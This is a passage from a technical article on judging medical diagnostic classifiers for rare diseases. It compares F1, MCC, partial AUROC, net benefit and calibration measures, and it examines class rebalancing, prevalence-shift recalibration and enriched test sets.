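The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the classifier's calls and the true diagnoses, with each coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and random calls score about 0:

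$$\text{MCC}=\frac{\text{TP}\cdot\text{TN}-\text{FP}\cdot\text{FN}}{\sqrt{(\text{TP}+\text{FP})(\text{TP}+\text{FN})(\text{TN}+\text{FP})(\text{TN}+\text{FN})}}$$

The other two measures are easier to relate to a clinic's work. To measure PPV at fixed sensitivity, testers lower the threshold until the classifier finds a set share of the cases (90% in the RARE25 competition), then report the PPV at that threshold. The number of false alarms per case found is FP divided by TP.

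The first column of results below shows the 10,000-person example. In the second, sensitivity and specificity are the same, but half the people have the disease. In the third, prevalence is 1% again, and the threshold is high enough that the classifier finds only 50 of the 100 sick people. The third column assumes, as before, that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

| | 90% sensitivity, 1% prevalence | 90% sensitivity, 50% prevalence | 50% sensitivity, 1% prevalence |
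|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| PPV at that sensitivity | 8.3% | 90% | 49% |
| False alarms per case found | 11 | 0.11 | 1 |

Balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, so it is the same in the first two columns. F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.15 because it is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller value. The MCC falls less. Its square equals (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (PPV + negative predictive value − 1), which is 0.80 × 0.082 in the 10,000-person example, so the MCC lies between those two factors.

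Radiology guides favour the measures that fall. Klontzas and colleagues strongly recommend F1 over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease, and call it ideal for someone who wants to avoid missed diagnoses while limiting false alarms. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* (Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, 2025) recommends both F1 and the MCC at a fixed threshold. These measures do expose false alarms that accuracy hides, but the last column of the table shows a problem with this advice. Raising the threshold increases the number of missed patients from 10 to 50, yet F1 more than triples. A developer who picked the threshold with the higher F1 would miss 40 more patients to avoid about 940 false alarms, without anyone having decided that this was a good trade.

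### Partial AUROC and the 2024 skin-lesion challenge

Scoring only the part of the ROC curve that a clinic might use is a compromise between judging a classifier at one threshold and judging it at all of them. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) did this in its 2024 competition. For the competition's images, an array of cameras photographed each patient's whole skin at once, and software cut out an image 15 mm across for each lesion it found. The entrants' programs scored every lesion for cancer, using the images, the software's measurements and basic facts such as age and body site.

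The final test set had 370,704 lesions from 935 patients. Only 342 were cancers, about one in 1,084. The organisers reasoned that a system supporting cancer diagnosis must miss few cancers, so they ignored the curve below 80% sensitivity. Their partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve but above a horizontal line at 80%:

$$\text{partial AUROC}=\int_{0.8}^{1}\text{specificity}(s)\,ds$$

Here $s$ is sensitivity. A perfect classifier gets 0.2 and a random one gets 0.02. Dividing the result by 0.2 gives the average specificity over sensitivities from 80% to 100%, so the winner's 0.1726 is an average specificity of about 86%.

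The organisers also reported how many lesions an expert would have to examine for each cancer found. The middle column below gives results for the winning program without "patient context", the features that compare a lesion with others on the same person, and the last column gives results for an earlier statistical model.

| | Winner | Winner without patient context | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
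| AUROC | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.704 |
| Partial AUROC | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Lesions per cancer found, 80% sensitivity | 51 | 73 | 874 |
| Lesions per cancer found, 90% sensitivity | 98 | 146 | 1,013 |

The earlier model was built only for melanoma, so judging it by its near-chance result on all skin cancers is harsh. Its partial AUROC on melanoma was 0.114. The first two columns are more instructive. Without patient context, 22 more lesions had to be examined to find each cancer at 80% sensitivity, although the AUROC fell by only about 0.01.

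At 80% sensitivity, the winning model flags about 14,000 lesions, or 15 per patient. At 90%, it flags about 32 per patient. About 98 of every 100 flagged lesions are harmless at the lower sensitivity and 99 at the higher, but the model could still be a real help to a dermatologist facing hundreds of lesions on one person.

The winner was not the best entry at either setting. The best entry at 80% sensitivity needed only 42 lesions per cancer, and the best at 90%, perhaps a different entry, needed 89. This can happen because partial AUROC averages over the whole range up to 100%, including sensitivities that would leave any clinic with too many lesions to examine. The competition's secondary measure fixed the workload instead. It was the share of cancers a dermatologist would find by examining each patient's 15 highest-scoring lesions, with every cancer patient counting equally. The winner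 reached 73% and the best entry on this measure reached 79%.

Small differences between the leading entries mean little. The five prize-winners scored within 0.001 of one another, and three had climbed more than 700 places from the interim leaderboard. The lesion counts are also somewhat optimistic, because Kurtansky and colleagues set the 80% and 90% thresholds on the test data. A clinic has to fix its threshold before it knows who is sick. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics, therefore insists that testers set such thresholds on separate data. Seventy-three experts agreed on the guide through repeated surveys.

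### Net benefit

How many false alarms is it worth accepting to find one more case? Net benefit starts from an answer to this question. Suppose that following up a sick person does an amount of good $B$, compared with missing the disease, and that following up a healthy person does an amount of harm $H$, compared with leaving them alone. For someone whose risk of disease is $p$, follow-up brings $pB-(1-p)H$ on average. The threshold probability $t$ is the risk at which this is zero, so that a doctor would be equally content to follow the person up or not:

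$$tB=(1-t)H\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{H}{B}=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 5% risk but not below it accepts 19 needless biopsies for each cancer found. One false alarm then does 1/19 as much harm as finding one case does good. Adding up the good and the harm for all $N$ people tested, and dividing by $B$ and $N$, gives:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{TP}}{N}-\frac{\text{FP}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

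In the 10,000-person example, net benefit at a 5% threshold probability is 0.009 − 0.099/19, or about 0.0038. This is equivalent to finding 38 cases per 10,000 people tested, or one in every 264, with no false alarms. Whoever pays for the testing can compare that benefit with the cost of testing 264 people. At a 10% threshold, net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099/9, or −0.002, so it would be better not to use the classifier.

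Net benefit is positive when TP/FP is greater than $t/(1-t)$, or equivalently when the PPV is greater than $t$, and negative when the PPV is less than $t$. The example's PPV is 8.3%, so the classifier helps people who would accept follow-up at a 5% risk and harms those who would want at least a 10% risk first.

Judging a classifier by its accuracy is the same as judging it by net benefit at a threshold probability of 50%. The weight $t/(1-t)$ is then 1, so net benefit equals the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of calling everyone normal.

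Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend expected cost when some errors are worse than others. It adds up the misses and false alarms, each multiplied by its cost. If a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs $t/(1-t)$, net benefit equals the prevalence minus the expected cost per person.

### Decision curves

Doctors rarely agree on a single threshold probability. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A 10% risk is a common threshold for choosing advanced surgery, but clinicians from several countries gave values between 5% and 40%. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit across such a range, alongside the net benefit of following up everyone and that of following up nobody (always zero).

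If the model outputs probabilities, its score threshold changes with the threshold probability. At a threshold probability of 5%, it flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. The table shows net cases found per 10,000 people at points on the decision curves for the 10,000-person example. The third column uses the original score threshold throughout. The fourth uses the score threshold that matches each threshold probability, assuming the same bell curves and correct probabilities.

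| Threshold probability | False alarms accepted per case | Fixed score threshold | Matching score threshold | Follow up everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 89 | 95 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 70 | 72 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 38 | 60 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | −20 | 49 | −1,000 |

At its fixed cutoff, the classifier does better than either following up everyone or following up no one when the threshold probability is between about 0.11% and 8.3%. The lower limit is the share of unflagged people who are sick (10 of 8,920). Below it, follow-up does so little harm compared with a miss that everyone should have it.

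The columns for fixed and matching thresholds also show that a threshold can have a positive net benefit without being the best choice. At a threshold probability of 5%, the original threshold is better than no testing, but a higher one would raise the gain from 38 net cases to 60. The average of 11 false alarms per case found hides how many the later cases add. Going from 50% to 90% sensitivity finds 40 more cases but adds about 940 false alarms, or more than 23 for each extra case. The last case found before reaching 90% adds about 99. The original threshold is the best choice only at a threshold probability of 1%, which is the prevalence. It also maximises balanced accuracy, but Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing thresholds that way because it uses the prevalence in place of a medical judgement about harm.

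### Properness and focus

Van Calster and colleagues judge performance measures by two criteria. The first is properness. A measure is proper if, on average, no predicted probabilities score better than the correct ones. It is strictly proper if only the correct ones achieve the best score, and semi-proper if others can tie with them. AUROC is semi-proper because it depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. The second criterion is a clear focus, which means that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or assess decisions with explicit weights for the harms of each error.

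In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, 17 of the 32 measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

A simulation shows how F1 fails the first. Van Calster and colleagues used a model with known true probabilities to generate 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, with a prevalence of about 30%. They set the threshold probability at 10%. They then distorted the probabilities, dividing those below a chosen cut-off by ten and pushing the rest close to 1. The distorted models therefore flagged only people whose true risk was above the cut-off, instead of everyone whose true risk was above 10%.

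| | Correct probabilities | Distorted, cut-off at the prevalence | Distorted, cut-off at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.408 | 0.678 | 0.737 |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.437 |
| MCC | 0.190 | 0.333 | 0.308 |
| Net benefit | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.096 |

Accuracy is highest for the model with the lowest net benefit. F1 and the MCC are higher for a distorted model than for the true model, whose correct probabilities give the highest net benefit.

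Something similar happened with real patients. Among 894 women with ovarian tumours, 23% more tumours were malignant than the ADNEX model predicted. Correcting the probabilities lowered F1 at the 10% threshold from 0.82 to 0.76 and accuracy from 79% to 69%, but net benefit barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. The correction did little to improve decisions at that threshold, but a developer who judged the model by F1 would have rejected the better-calibrated probabilities.

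F1 fails the second criterion because it leaves out true negatives. This gives the errors a relative importance that nobody has chosen or stated. It also makes the score depend on which group the developer labels "positive". In the 10,000-person example, F1 is 0.15 when "positive" means sick and 0.95 when it means healthy. The MCC is 0.26 either way, which is one reason it meets the criterion of focus.

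Maier-Hein and colleagues defend F1 and the MCC with a screening example. A system finds almost every case of a rare disease, but only about half the cases it flags are real. Sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, while a normalized expected cost of about 1 suggests that the system is no better than guessing. Only F1 and the MCC match the intuition that the system is "quite good, but not perfect". The example shows that sensitivity and specificity can be too flattering, but it is less convincing against expected cost. The cost is about 1 because half the alarms are false and the calculation weights a miss and a false alarm equally. People judge the system good because they think a miss is worse, and they can include that belief in expected cost by giving misses a higher weight.

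A measure that fails a criterion can still be useful as a description. Sensitivity is improper too, since flagging everyone gives 100%, but the people running a programme need to know how many cases it misses. Van Calster and colleagues allow researchers to report sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with negative predictive value, in addition to their four essentials. Those are AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome group. The last of these is especially useful for a rare disease because it can show a few sick people with very low scores, whom an average would hide.

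### Should a programme fix its sensitivity?

The sharpest disagreement is over targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Van Calster and colleagues argue that such a target has no basis in decision analysis, even though it sounds reasonable, because the same target can imply very different threshold probabilities.

With the bell curves from the running example, finding the last case needed to reach 90% sensitivity adds 99 false alarms at 1% prevalence and nine at 10% prevalence. With a weaker classifier (AUROC 0.85), it adds about 220 at 1% prevalence. A programme that requires 90% sensitivity in all three situations is putting three different values on finding a cancer, although the cancer and the follow-up test may be the same.

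*Metrics Reloaded* nevertheless includes fixed targets among its recommended strategies, for cases where the medical problem supplies one. Its example is reporting specificity at 95% sensitivity. Five people, including Van Calster, are authors of both works, and both groups worry about metrics that don't reflect clinical needs. In *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) attribute much of medical AI's failure to reach clinics to flawed validation.

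A sensitivity target is practical because a programme can use it without trustworthy probabilities or some agreement about harms, both of which it would need to apply a threshold probability directly. It can rank its cases and choose the score that finds 90% of the abnormal ones. Screening programmes also have a reason to set the target high, since a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. Klontzas and colleagues make this point about screening tests, and Kurtansky and colleagues used it to justify the sensitivity floor in the ISIC challenge. This reasoning supports high sensitivity in general, but it doesn't explain why the floor should be 80% and not 70% or 95%.

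A fixed sensitivity target is a sound basis for comparing classifiers. If two classifiers find the same number of cases among the same patients, the one with fewer false alarms has the higher net benefit at every threshold probability, so the comparison doesn't require agreement on the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. PPV at 90% sensitivity is therefore a fair way to compare classifiers at that sensitivity, though their ranking may change at 80%. Partial AUROC lacks this guarantee because it averages over many operating points, as the ISIC results show.

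The objection holds when a programme uses a sensitivity target to decide where to set its threshold, or whether to screen at all. The programme should then at least work out how many extra false alarms come with detecting the last few cases, and ask whether doctors and patients would accept that number. If the programme is replacing an existing test, a more natural target is that test's sensitivity. It can then check whether the new test produces fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity.

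### When the probabilities are wrong

Acting on a threshold probability of 5% makes sense only if about 5% of people with a predicted risk of 5% have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration:

- Mean calibration compares the total number of cases with the number predicted.
- Weak calibration also requires that the predictions are, on average, neither too extreme nor too close together.
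- Moderate calibration requires the predicted and observed risks to match at every level of predicted risk.
- Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which is unachievable in practice.

A calibration plot tests the moderate level by showing observed risk against predicted risk. Many researchers reduce the plot to one number, the expected calibration error. They sort people into groups by predicted risk, take the gap between the average prediction $\bar p_g$ and the observed share of cases $\bar y_g$ in each group $g$, and weight the gaps by group size:

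$$\text{expected calibration error}=\sum_g\frac{N_g}{N}\,\big|\bar p_g-\bar y_g\big|$$

The weights are the problem when disease is rare. Nearly everyone has a low predicted risk, so nearly all the weight falls on people whom the classifier correctly considers healthy. Suppose a classifier gives these predictions to 10,000 people, 100 of them sick:

| People | Predicted risk | Sick | Observed risk |
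|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 20 | 20% |
| 900 | 2% | 58 | 6.4% |
| 9,000 | 0.24% | 22 | 0.24% |

The predictions are badly wrong for the 1,000 people who matter most. The first group's actual risk is a third of the predicted risk, and the second group's is three times the predicted risk. Yet the expected calibration error is only 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points, because the predictions for the other 9,000 people are accurate.

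The usual choice of ten equal-sized groups makes the problem worse. The 1,000 people with the highest predictions then form one group, with an average prediction of 7.8% and an observed risk of 7.8%. The two errors cancel, so the calibration error is about zero. The predicted total of 100 cases also exactly matches the actual total.

A programme with a threshold probability of 5% would follow up only the first group and find 20 cases. It would leave out the second group, whose true risk is above 5%, and miss the 58 cases in it. With correct probabilities, it would follow up both groups and its net benefit would rise from about 0.0016 to 0.0029. AUROC would not reveal the error in the probabilities, because the three groups are still ranked in the right order.

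A low Brier score, which Klontzas and colleagues treat as a sign of good calibration, can also be misleading. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), so a perfect score is 0. At 1% prevalence, a program that gives every person a risk of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0099 and an expected calibration error of zero, but it can't tell a sick person from a healthy one.

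*Metrics Reloaded* also lists class-wise calibration error, which treats each diagnosis separately. This helps when a classifier covers many diagnoses and a common one would otherwise dominate the result. For a rare diagnosis, though, most people have predictions near zero, so weighting by group size still gives them most of the weight.

Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed calibration plot with confidence intervals to any single number. For a rare disease, the plot should zoom in on predicted risks near the threshold and give the number of sick people in each part of that range. In the example above, a plot of predicted risks from 0% to 10% would show that people with a predicted risk of 2% have a true risk of 6.4%, and that this estimate is based on 58 cases.

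## Does rebalancing the training data improve detection?

Developers with few abnormal cases often rebalance the training data so that sick and healthy people count equally. They worry that a classifier trained on 100 sick people and 9,900 healthy ones will learn to classify everyone as healthy. At the default threshold of 0.5, such a classifier may flag almost nobody even when its probabilities are correct, because few people in a screening population have a risk above 50%. Lowering the threshold solves that problem without retraining, so rebalancing is worthwhile only if it also makes the classifier better at separating sick people from healthy ones.

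### What the methods change

Most classifiers learn by minimising the log loss, which adds up a penalty for every training case. If $q_i$ is the predicted probability that person $i$ is sick, the penalty is $-\log q_i$ for a sick person and $-\log(1-q_i)$ for a healthy one. Each class can also have a weight:

$$\text{loss}=-w_1\sum_{\text{sick}}\log q_i\;-\;w_0\sum_{\text{healthy}}\log(1-q_i)$$

Ordinary training sets both weights to 1. The table shows four ways of balancing the 100 sick and 9,900 healthy people.

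| Method | What the developer does | Resulting training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random oversampling | Repeats sick cases | Each sick person appears about 99 times |
| Random undersampling | Discards healthy cases | 100 sick and 100 healthy people remain |
| SMOTE | Invents new sick cases | About 9,800 artificial cases join the 100 real ones |
| Class weights | Sets $w_1=99$ and $w_0=1$ | Everyone appears once, but sick people count 99 times |

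SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) takes a sick person, finds the sick people with the most similar measurements (usually five), and places an artificial case somewhere on the line between that person and one of them. Oversampling and class weights change the loss in nearly the same way, because a case that appears 99 times adds its penalty 99 times, as it would with a weight of 99.

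Focal loss instead weights each case by how badly the classifier does on it. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, focal loss multiplies the penalty by $(1-p)^\gamma$, and developers often set $\gamma$ to 2. The penalty for a healthy person with a predicted risk of 1% then falls to 0.01% of its original size, while the penalty for a sick person with a predicted risk of 10% falls to 81%. This stops thousands of easy healthy cases from dominating the total penalty, but it also distorts the probabilities. With $\gamma=2$, the predicted risk that minimises the expected loss for someone with a true risk of 1% is about 15%.

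During training, logit adjustment adds the logarithm of the sick-to-healthy ratio to the network's output, the log-odds $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, before calculating the loss. This constant is about −4.6 when there is one sick person for every 99 healthy ones. Developers leave it out when they use the network, so the scores come out as if the two classes had been equally common. They can get a similar result by training normally and subtracting the constant from the output afterwards.

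### Converting a score to a new prevalence

Suppose that a set of findings $z$ occurs with frequency $f_1(z)$ among sick people and $f_0(z)$ among healthy ones, and that $\pi$ is the prevalence in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with those findings is sick are:

$$\frac{q(z)}{1-q(z)}=\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Rebalancing changes only the last factor, the prior odds, which is the same for everyone. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, use this to prove that changing the class shares moves everyone's true log-odds by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. It also gives a way to undo the change:

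$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}$$

For example, a model trained on equal classes gives someone a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds were 1 in training but are 1/99 at 1% prevalence, so the new odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the person's risk is 8.3%. The PPV in the 10,000-person example is also 8.3%, because a flag there is nine times as common among sick people as among healthy ones.

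| Score after training on equal classes | Risk at 10% prevalence | Risk at 1% prevalence | Risk at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced model's scores therefore flags everyone whose risk of disease is at least equal to its prevalence. If 1% of people have the disease and a clinic wants to follow up those with at least a 5% risk, it would need a threshold of about 0.84.

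### Better ranking or a lower threshold

A model trained on rebalanced data can find more cases than the original because it ranks patients better, or only because all its scores are higher. Comparing the two models at a threshold of 0.5 can't separate these effects. The next table shows the 10,000-person example with the same bell curves as before, assuming that each model has learned the correct probabilities for its own training data.

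| Training data | Threshold | Sick people found | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 0.965 |
| Equal classes | 0.5 | 90 | 990 | 0.965 |
| Original | 0.01 | 90 | 990 | 0.965 |

The original and rebalanced models rank everyone identically, and the original with a threshold of 0.01 flags the same people as the rebalanced model with a threshold of 0.5. If both use 0.5, rebalancing seems to triple the sensitivity. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.90, while F1 falls from 0.43 to 0.15, so a developer could report either a large improvement or a large loss.

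*Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?* (2021) notes that class weights improve accuracy on the rare class but reduce it on the common one. Moving the threshold can do the same, so this trade-off alone is not evidence of better detection. A fair comparison sets each model's threshold so that both find the same share of cases, say 90%, and then counts the false alarms. AUROC is also unaffected by a uniform shift in the scores, but it may not reveal changes in the part of the ranking that a clinic uses.

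Patient data show the same pattern. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant from the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on its inner wall. The logistic regression models were trained on 2,695 women, 518 of whom had malignant tumours, and tested on another 674. With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, standard logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. After oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, sensitivity rose to 69–75% and specificity fell to 74–78%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave results in the same ranges. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

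### The cost to calibration

The rebalanced ovarian models greatly overestimated risk. The calibration intercept is one measure of this. It is the constant that must be added to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. It should be 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high. The intercept was about 0.06 for the model trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing. The prior-odds formula predicts that rebalancing these data would shift the intercept by −1.44, so a woman with a true risk of 19% would get a score of about 50%. If doctors acted on those scores with a threshold probability of 30% or more, net benefit would be negative.

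Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 situations, with 2,500 or 5,000 people in the training data, between 3 and 24 predictors, and three levels of prevalence. They repeated each simulation 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new people. The observed intercepts are close to those that the formula predicts:

| Prevalence | Intercept predicted by the formula | Median intercept after rebalancing |
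|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

No rebalancing method had a higher median AUROC than training on the original data. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when cases were scarce. With 2,500 people and a prevalence of 1%, undersampling leaves about 25 sick people and 25 healthy ones, too few for standard logistic regression with 24 predictors to converge.

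Re-estimating the intercept usually corrected the average predicted risk. However, SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, had also made the predictions too extreme, which changing the intercept can't fix. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, corrected models trained on rebalanced data with a formula derived from the sampling. This generally improved calibration and left AUROC the same, but it only corrects miscalibration that training on the original data would have avoided.

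Logistic regression is a simple method, so Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, also tested five others, including random forests, which average many decision trees, and support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary. They tested each of the six methods with four kinds of rebalancing and with none, in 18 simulated situations. On average, no rebalanced model was better calibrated than the same method trained on the original data.

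The results for ranking were more mixed. At 2% prevalence, rebalancing improved the AUROC of support vector machines and random forests, but lowered that of XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. The proof that rebalancing preserves the ranking applies to true probabilities, and a model fitted to limited data may estimate them poorly. Some of these simulations had only about 18 sick people in the training data. After recalibration, undersampling sometimes left support vector machines and random forests slightly better calibrated too. Developers using those two methods therefore have some reason to try rebalancing, provided that they compare models with and without it at the same sensitivity.

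Van Smeden and Van Calster co-wrote all three of these works, so an independent test on real patients is useful. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes in 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. They compared training on the original data with training on data rebalanced by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, while the Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

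Their results for undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the dataset had, are typical. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.83 whether it was trained on the original, oversampled or undersampled data, but its calibration intercept fell from −0.20 with the original data to −3.27 with oversampling and −3.42 with undersampling.

AUROC clearly improved in only one dataset, where the task was to predict low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its AUPRC, which is more sensitive to the top of the ranking, from 0.22 to 0.19. A hospital that acts only on the highest scores might therefore be worse off. Andersen and colleagues tested only rebalancing to equal class shares, and they caution that their findings may not apply to very small, highly imbalanced datasets.

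Some newly published models also overestimate risk. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (2026) reports calibration intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91 and attributes them to aggressive rebalancing. The best model's Brier score was 0.085, slightly worse than the 0.083 from giving every patient the average risk. These estimates are rough because the test set had only 13 deaths.

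### Image classifiers with few abnormal cases

Most of this evidence comes from models with a modest number of measurements per patient. An image network also has to learn which visual features matter, and it usually trains on small batches. At 1% prevalence, almost three-quarters of batches of 32 images contain no abnormal image. Oversampling puts abnormal images in nearly every batch, which could help the network learn to recognise them.

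Published comparisons don't settle whether rebalancing the training data improves detection. *LightHybridNet* (2026) describes a network for detecting several diseases in photographs of the back of the eye. Its AUROC was 0.983 with oversampling, 0.975 with a sampler that picks rare diagnoses more often, and 0.921 with undersampling. All three methods rebalance the data, so there is no result for the original mix. The oversampled training set was also nearly five times the size of the undersampled one, and the developers altered images to add variety. The comparison gives good reason not to discard images, but only weak evidence that rebalancing improves detection.

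*A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (2026) reports that the image network DenseNet-169 had an AUROC of 0.866 with ordinary training, 0.861 with oversampling, 0.862 with class weights and 0.847 with undersampling. However, the reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 48% of the test cases were positive. The result is therefore little evidence about rebalancing when positives are rare, unless the training set was far less balanced than the test set.

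Altering the copies could improve ranking where plain repetition does not. Rotated, distorted or artificial images change the mix of appearances within the abnormal class, so they no longer affect the log-odds equally for every patient. Guéneau and colleagues show this mathematically, and in their simulations the ranking improved most when they added artificial cases close to the boundary between the classes. For a real disease, success depends on whether the artificial cases look like the patients the clinic will see.

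More real cases may help more than any of these methods. In Altman's study of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, most of the detectors gave each positive recording about 465 times the weight of a negative one. Five attempts to improve the results with more varied or more complex models brought no clear gain, but training on all 115 positive recordings instead of 90% of them raised the strongest detector's average precision by 0.027.

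### Adapting a trained classifier to the clinic

A classifier trained on an unusual mix of cases need not be retrained for every clinic. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, propose a workflow that needs only an estimate of how common each diagnosis is there:

1. Estimate the prevalence of each diagnosis in the clinic, for example from medical records or epidemiological studies.
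2. Recalibrate the classifier for that prevalence.
3. Measure performance by expected cost, calculated with the clinic's prevalence.
4. For each patient, choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.
5. Test the result on cases from the clinic.

In the recalibration step, a network's raw outputs $\varphi(x)$, one for each diagnosis, become:

$$\frac{\varphi(x)}{t}+b$$

The number $t$ makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and $b$ raises or lowers the probability of each diagnosis. To find both, developers minimise the log loss on held-back cases, weighting each diagnosis by its prevalence in the clinic divided by its prevalence in those cases. Many developers fit only $t$, which is called temperature scaling. That can't correct for a change in prevalence, because a probability of 0.5 in a two-way classifier stays at 0.5 whatever $t$ is. If the classifier was already well calibrated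 on the held-back cases, the fitted $b$ amounts to the prior-odds correction.

Flagging everyone whose risk is at least the threshold probability minimizes the expected loss when misses and false alarms are weighted as in net benefit.

Godau and colleagues tested the workflow on 30 public image tasks, including endoscopy, X-rays, MRI and microscopy. They trained one network per task, then varied the mix of test cases from equally common classes to a mix in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without recalibration, calibration error generally grew as the classes became less equal, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. Adjusting both $t$ and $b$ for the new prevalence kept the error close to zero. In the two-way tasks, it also reduced expected cost by 25% on average. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer to the new mixes. At the most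 uneven mix, F1 differed from its value on the development test set by up to 0.46 before recalibration and 0.35 after it. Expected cost remained reliable even when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong.

Few researchers take these steps. Among 53 works that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration, and about three-quarters did not say how they turned scores into decisions. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds evidence that developers can estimate the clinic's prevalence from the data.

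The classes in the experiments were much less imbalanced than in screening. In a two-way task, a ratio of ten to one means a prevalence of about 9%, whereas a prevalence of 1% means a ratio of 99 to one. The experiments also gave every error the same weight, so the 25% reduction is in the share of wrong answers. With equal weights, the best rule for the 10,000-person example would flag only people with a risk above 50% and miss about 70 of the 100 sick people. A screening programme would have to choose its own weights for missed cases and false alarms.

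The correction also assumes that only the prevalence has changed. Sick and healthy people in the clinic must each resemble the same group in the development data, which is why the last step calls for cases from the clinic. Different equipment or patients can break this assumption. When Altman compared the same type of detector on two ECG collections, the cutoff score for the top 1% of recordings was 0.0336 in one and 0.0125 in the other. Altman's final system therefore reports how a recording ranks against a fixed reference set instead of presenting its score as a probability of disease.

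## How should the abnormal test cases be chosen?

Correcting a classifier or its test results for a clinic's prevalence works only if the sick and healthy people in the data resemble those in the clinic. Suppose testers need 100 patients with a disease that affects 1% of people. They can test about 10,000 people in the order they arrive, or they can look up 100 known patients in a hospital archive and add a few hundred healthy people. Using the archive saves a great deal of work. Arithmetic can correct for the resulting change in the share of sick people, but not for any change in the kinds of sick and healthy people the test includes.

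In consecutive sampling, testers include everyone who meets the entry criteria during a set period, such as all women screened in one year. In case-control selection, they pick diseased and healthy people separately and so choose the ratio. This nearly always produces an enriched test set, which has a larger share of abnormal cases than is found in the clinic. Testers can also enrich a consecutive series by adding known cases.

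*Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) reviewed 16 studies of programs that read brain scans. Ten tested consecutive cases, four added cases of the disease in question, and one used a method that was unclear. The remaining study, on bleeding in the brain, left out patients whose scan request did not contain the word "hemorrhage". This probably removed the bleeds that no doctor had suspected, where a program could help most.

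### What a larger share of sick people changes

Suppose testers keep all 100 sick people from the 10,000-person example but only 500 of the 9,900 healthy ones, chosen at random.

| | Everyone | Enriched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 100 |
| Healthy people | 9,900 | 500 |
| True positives | 90 | 90 |
| False positives | 990 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
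| PPV | 8.3% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

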